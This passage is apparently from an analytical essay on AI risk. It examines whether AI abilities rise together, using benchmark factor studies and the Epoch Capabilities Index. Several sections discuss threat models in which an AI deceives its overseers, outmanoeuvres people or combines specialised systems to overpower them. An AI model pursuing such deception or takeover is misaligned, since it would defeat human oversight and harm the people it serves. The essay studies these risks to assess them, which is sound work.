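| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66%, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different statistical methods. Taken at face value, they suggest that AI models have a stronger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac offer other possible explanations for the difference. AI tests often have hundreds of questions, so chance affects the scores less, and a model doesn't get tired. Their tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, and none measured spatial ability. Three of the twelve were collections of factual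 questions that correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, which is close to counting the same test three times. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure that it reflected intelligence rather than learned expertise.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that the factors found in such studies depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are included. For example, the five tests behind the 90% result did not include a certain set of hard knowledge questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found that scores on those questions had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores for writing short programs.

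Burnell and colleagues' three factors were reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, the last of which is mainly skill at predicting the next word. The other early study couldn't have found a language-modelling factor because it included no language-modelling tests. The three factors are compatible with a weak general factor, because the correlations between them range from 0.22 to 0.51. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two of the 29 models, both from OpenAI, which scored more than three standard deviations above the average. No other model scored much more than one above it.

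### How the Epoch index works

The best-known single number for AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models that may never have taken the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which is its score on the index.
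- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale.
- $\alpha_b$ is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, meaning that scores near 50% rise faster with capability. A model at 140 on the index should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

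The formula allows each model only one capability, so the index assumes a single scale instead of discovering one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this assumption fits very well, with models' real scores close to those the index predicts. A separate analysis that did not assume a single scale found one large dimension, which accounted for about half the variance. That analysis had to estimate many missing scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

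The second dimension was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude's lead in software had lasted through most generations, while its weakness in maths had nearly disappeared in the two most recent models. The pattern looks more like a result of Anthropic's choice of what to work on than a fixed trade-off between coding and maths.

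Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its domain. A machine that designed AI better than anyone but did little else might therefore score low too, although it would have the ability that step two requires.

The separate indices for maths and software can't show whether AI has improved faster at one than at the other. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so their similar rise isn't evidence that the two abilities have risen together. The indices can still show that a model is better at maths than at other things.

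### Which of the five abilities the tests cover

A general factor can only connect abilities that somebody tested. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with scores for 264 models. Sorted by the five abilities, the coverage looks like this:

| Ability | Examples in the index | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, Mystery Game Puzzles | Good |
| AI design skill | PostTrainBench, WeirdML, several coding tests | Partial |
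| Modelling people | No obvious example | Little or none |
| Language | SuperGLUE, LAMBADA, a creative-writing test | Good |
| Forecasting | No obvious example | Little or none |

The sorting is rough, since a good story or an office task also requires some understanding of people. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had begun to track forecasting benchmarks, but tracking a benchmark doesn't add it to the index. The early factor studies had the same gap. Burnell and colleagues' tests covered reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, and Ilić and Gignac's covered knowledge, reading, everyday reasoning and maths.

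So the benchmarks mostly show that AI models good at one of language, reasoning, coding and maths tend to be good at the other three. The argument depends most on a link between AI design skill and the abilities for outmanoeuvring people, and the factor studies and the index provide the least evidence about that link.

Some evidence from outside these studies favours the view that the abilities arrive at around the same time. Between 2023 and 2026, the best AI systems improved greatly at all five, and they reached roughly the level of superforecasters within about a year of beating elite debaters at changing opinions. But this is a single case, in which a few companies were building general-purpose products with rapidly growing resources.

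The correlations can also fail at the edge of what a test covers. For example, the models that solved the ARC puzzles made little progress in the ARC games. *The Epoch Brief* describes another gap, found by testing whether models get better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch saw little evidence that they learn from experience. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

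### Correlation across models and cause within one

Even a perfect correlation between two abilities wouldn't show that raising one raises the other. People with long arms usually have long legs, but an operation that lengthened someone's arms wouldn't lengthen their legs. For AI models, the obvious common cause is time. Newer models usually have more computing power and better data, which can improve abilities that have no effect on each other.

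Suppose that two companies each release one model a year, and that their scores are:

| Year | Company | AI design | Modelling people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | A | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | B | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | A | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | B | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the two abilities correlate at 0.92, and a factor study would find a very strong general factor. But in every year, the model that is better at AI design is worse at modelling people. If Company B got its lead in design by taking effort away from modelling people, raising one ability would have lowered the other.

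Epoch AI's data have this problem to some degree. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the median was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same one (0.79). But it warns that the range of release dates matters substantially. One benchmark in the comparison includes models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Among models released within a few months of each other, the correlations could be much lower. Model size is another shared cause of high scores. Ilić and Gignac found that it correlated with their general factor at 0.54, and Burnell and colleagues found that larger models did better on all three of their factors.

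*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the pattern, "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

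The post describes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. If there were only one ability to improve, Anthropic's success at software should have made its models just as exceptional at maths. Stronger evidence, according to the post, is the money that developers spend on specialised training data. But the post also describes how early language models beat specialised programs at many tasks just by learning to predict text, as one would expect in a deep world. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and may differ from one pair of abilities to another.

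The best way to test whether the abilities rise together is to change one deliberately and measure the others. Burnell and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this test, because some of their models had received instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Across all 29 models, instruction tuning correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) but negatively with language modelling (−0.50).

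The scores for individual models allow a closer comparison, because OpenAI had released models of the same size with and without the training. In the smallest pair, the tuned model scored far lower on language modelling (−4.00 against −0.51) and almost the same on reasoning. In the largest pair, the tuned model scored far higher on reasoning (3.58 against −0.02) and slightly higher on language modelling. The pairs may differ in other ways, and these models are very old. Still, the same kind of training can accompany a loss in language modelling in a small model and gains in both abilities in a large one, so a correlation found in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

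This affects Bostrom's claim that a machine could use design skill to acquire the abilities it lacks. In a deep world, this would take little effort, because improving the machine's general ability would also make it better at predicting and persuading people. In a contingent world, the machine would have to work on each ability separately and find the data for each. An AI that did research very quickly might manage that. But a machine working by itself would first have to notice which abilities it lacked, whereas human developers have had customers to tell them.

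### Realists, pluralists and strange intelligence

The deep and contingent worlds resemble the realist and pluralist views of intelligence. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, the two camps interpret the same results in opposite ways. When larger models improve at many tasks at once, a realist thinks they are converging on a universal form of intelligence. A pluralist attributes the improvement to large datasets that contain patterns from many subjects, and to developers optimising for their own benchmarks. When a model fails at something easy, the realist expects more training to fix it, while the pluralist thinks the failure reveals a difference in kind.

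A general factor can't settle whether the five abilities rise together, because both sides can explain it. People can also combine the views, for example by believing that intelligence is a single thing but testing every domain separately because no good universal test exists yet.

The argument for dangerous superintelligence doesn't require realism. A department store can outsell a small shop in shoes, books and furniture without a single underlying talent for selling, and a machine could surpass people in many unrelated abilities in the same way. Realism makes it easier to believe that this will happen quickly and without separate work on each ability. The strictest pluralists say that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is meaningless. Even if they are right, one side would still win a contest between a machine and its overseers.

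Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a view close to pluralism. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman performance in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and occasional brilliance with mistakes that almost no one would make. They accept that a system can be more or less general, depending on how many goals it can achieve in how many environments. But they reject a single scale of generality because, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, the ranking would depend on the weight given to each task, and they think no set of weights is clearly right.

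They also conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is broadly capable either, because the link between IQ scores and other abilities was established in people and may not hold in machines.

Their case against a single scale is strongest for everything minds do, including seeing, grasping objects and responding to emotion. It is weaker for the text-based tests usually given to language models. They say a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, but abilities correlate fairly strongly on those tests. One number may therefore summarize reasonably well how good a model is at what the benchmarks measure.

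Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless levels of it can be ranked. This is correct, but a defender can avoid the problem by referring only to growth in AI design skill, as Chalmers's restatement allows. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine with great strengths and some weaknesses is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually everything. If so, superintelligence as Bostrom defines it may never arrive, but, as Dung points out, a machine might overpower people without meeting that definition. Its weaknesses would help people only if they mattered in a conflict and people found them in time.

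### Talking about capabilities instead

Some people who work on AI risk would rather talk about "capabilities" or "competence" than "intelligence", and would replace "superintelligence" with something like "superhuman capabilities". Their reasons are mostly about communication. The word "intelligence" makes people think of consciousness or of being good at maths, when the ability to win at politics might be more dangerous. It also leads people to object that a machine doesn't truly understand anything, which is irrelevant if the machine can do the harmful thing anyway.

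In these terms, the argument has two main claims:

1. People are on course to build AI systems with very general capabilities.
2. Systems with very general capabilities are likely to outcompete or overpower people.

Talking about "general capabilities" instead of "intelligence" is an improvement, because it avoids disputes about consciousness and understanding and prompts people to ask which capabilities are meant. But the argument now relies on the word "general" for much of what it used to get from "intelligence". If someone calls a system generally capable because of its scores in coding, maths and language, and then says that it can therefore deceive its overseers, they still haven't shown that the ability to deceive comes with the abilities that were tested. The original argument had the same gap.

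The restatement also makes it easier to object that, if deception is a separate capability, developers could leave it out. The usual answer is that a system trained to be useful and to model the world well will learn to deceive even if nobody intends it to. That may be right, but it is a claim that abilities rise together, and it still needs evidence after the word "intelligence" is dropped.

How much this matters depends on how many abilities a dangerous plan requires. Suppose a plan requires superhuman ability in AI design, forecasting and modelling people, and each ability has a 50% chance of arriving by some date.

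| | Chance that all three have arrived | Chance that at least one has |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities arrive independently | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| The abilities always arrive together | 50% | 50% |

If the abilities always arrive together, the plan is four times as likely to be possible by that date as it would be if they arrived independently. People would also get less warning, because no single ability would appear first. If the abilities arrive independently, there is a 75% chance that by then people will have one or two of them to study but not all three. The correlation doesn't affect a plan that requires only one ability, such as a cyberattack by a superhuman hacker.

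The abilities don't have to be in the same model, either. The best system on ForecastBench combines several language models, and an AI agent could send its forecasting questions to one program and its negotiations to another. A collection of specialised systems could therefore have all the abilities a plan requires, even in a fully contingent world. Something would still have to coordinate them towards a single goal, and people could cut the connections between them. A company could make this harder by keeping its best research, forecasting and negotiating systems apart, but they are probably more useful to customers when they work together.
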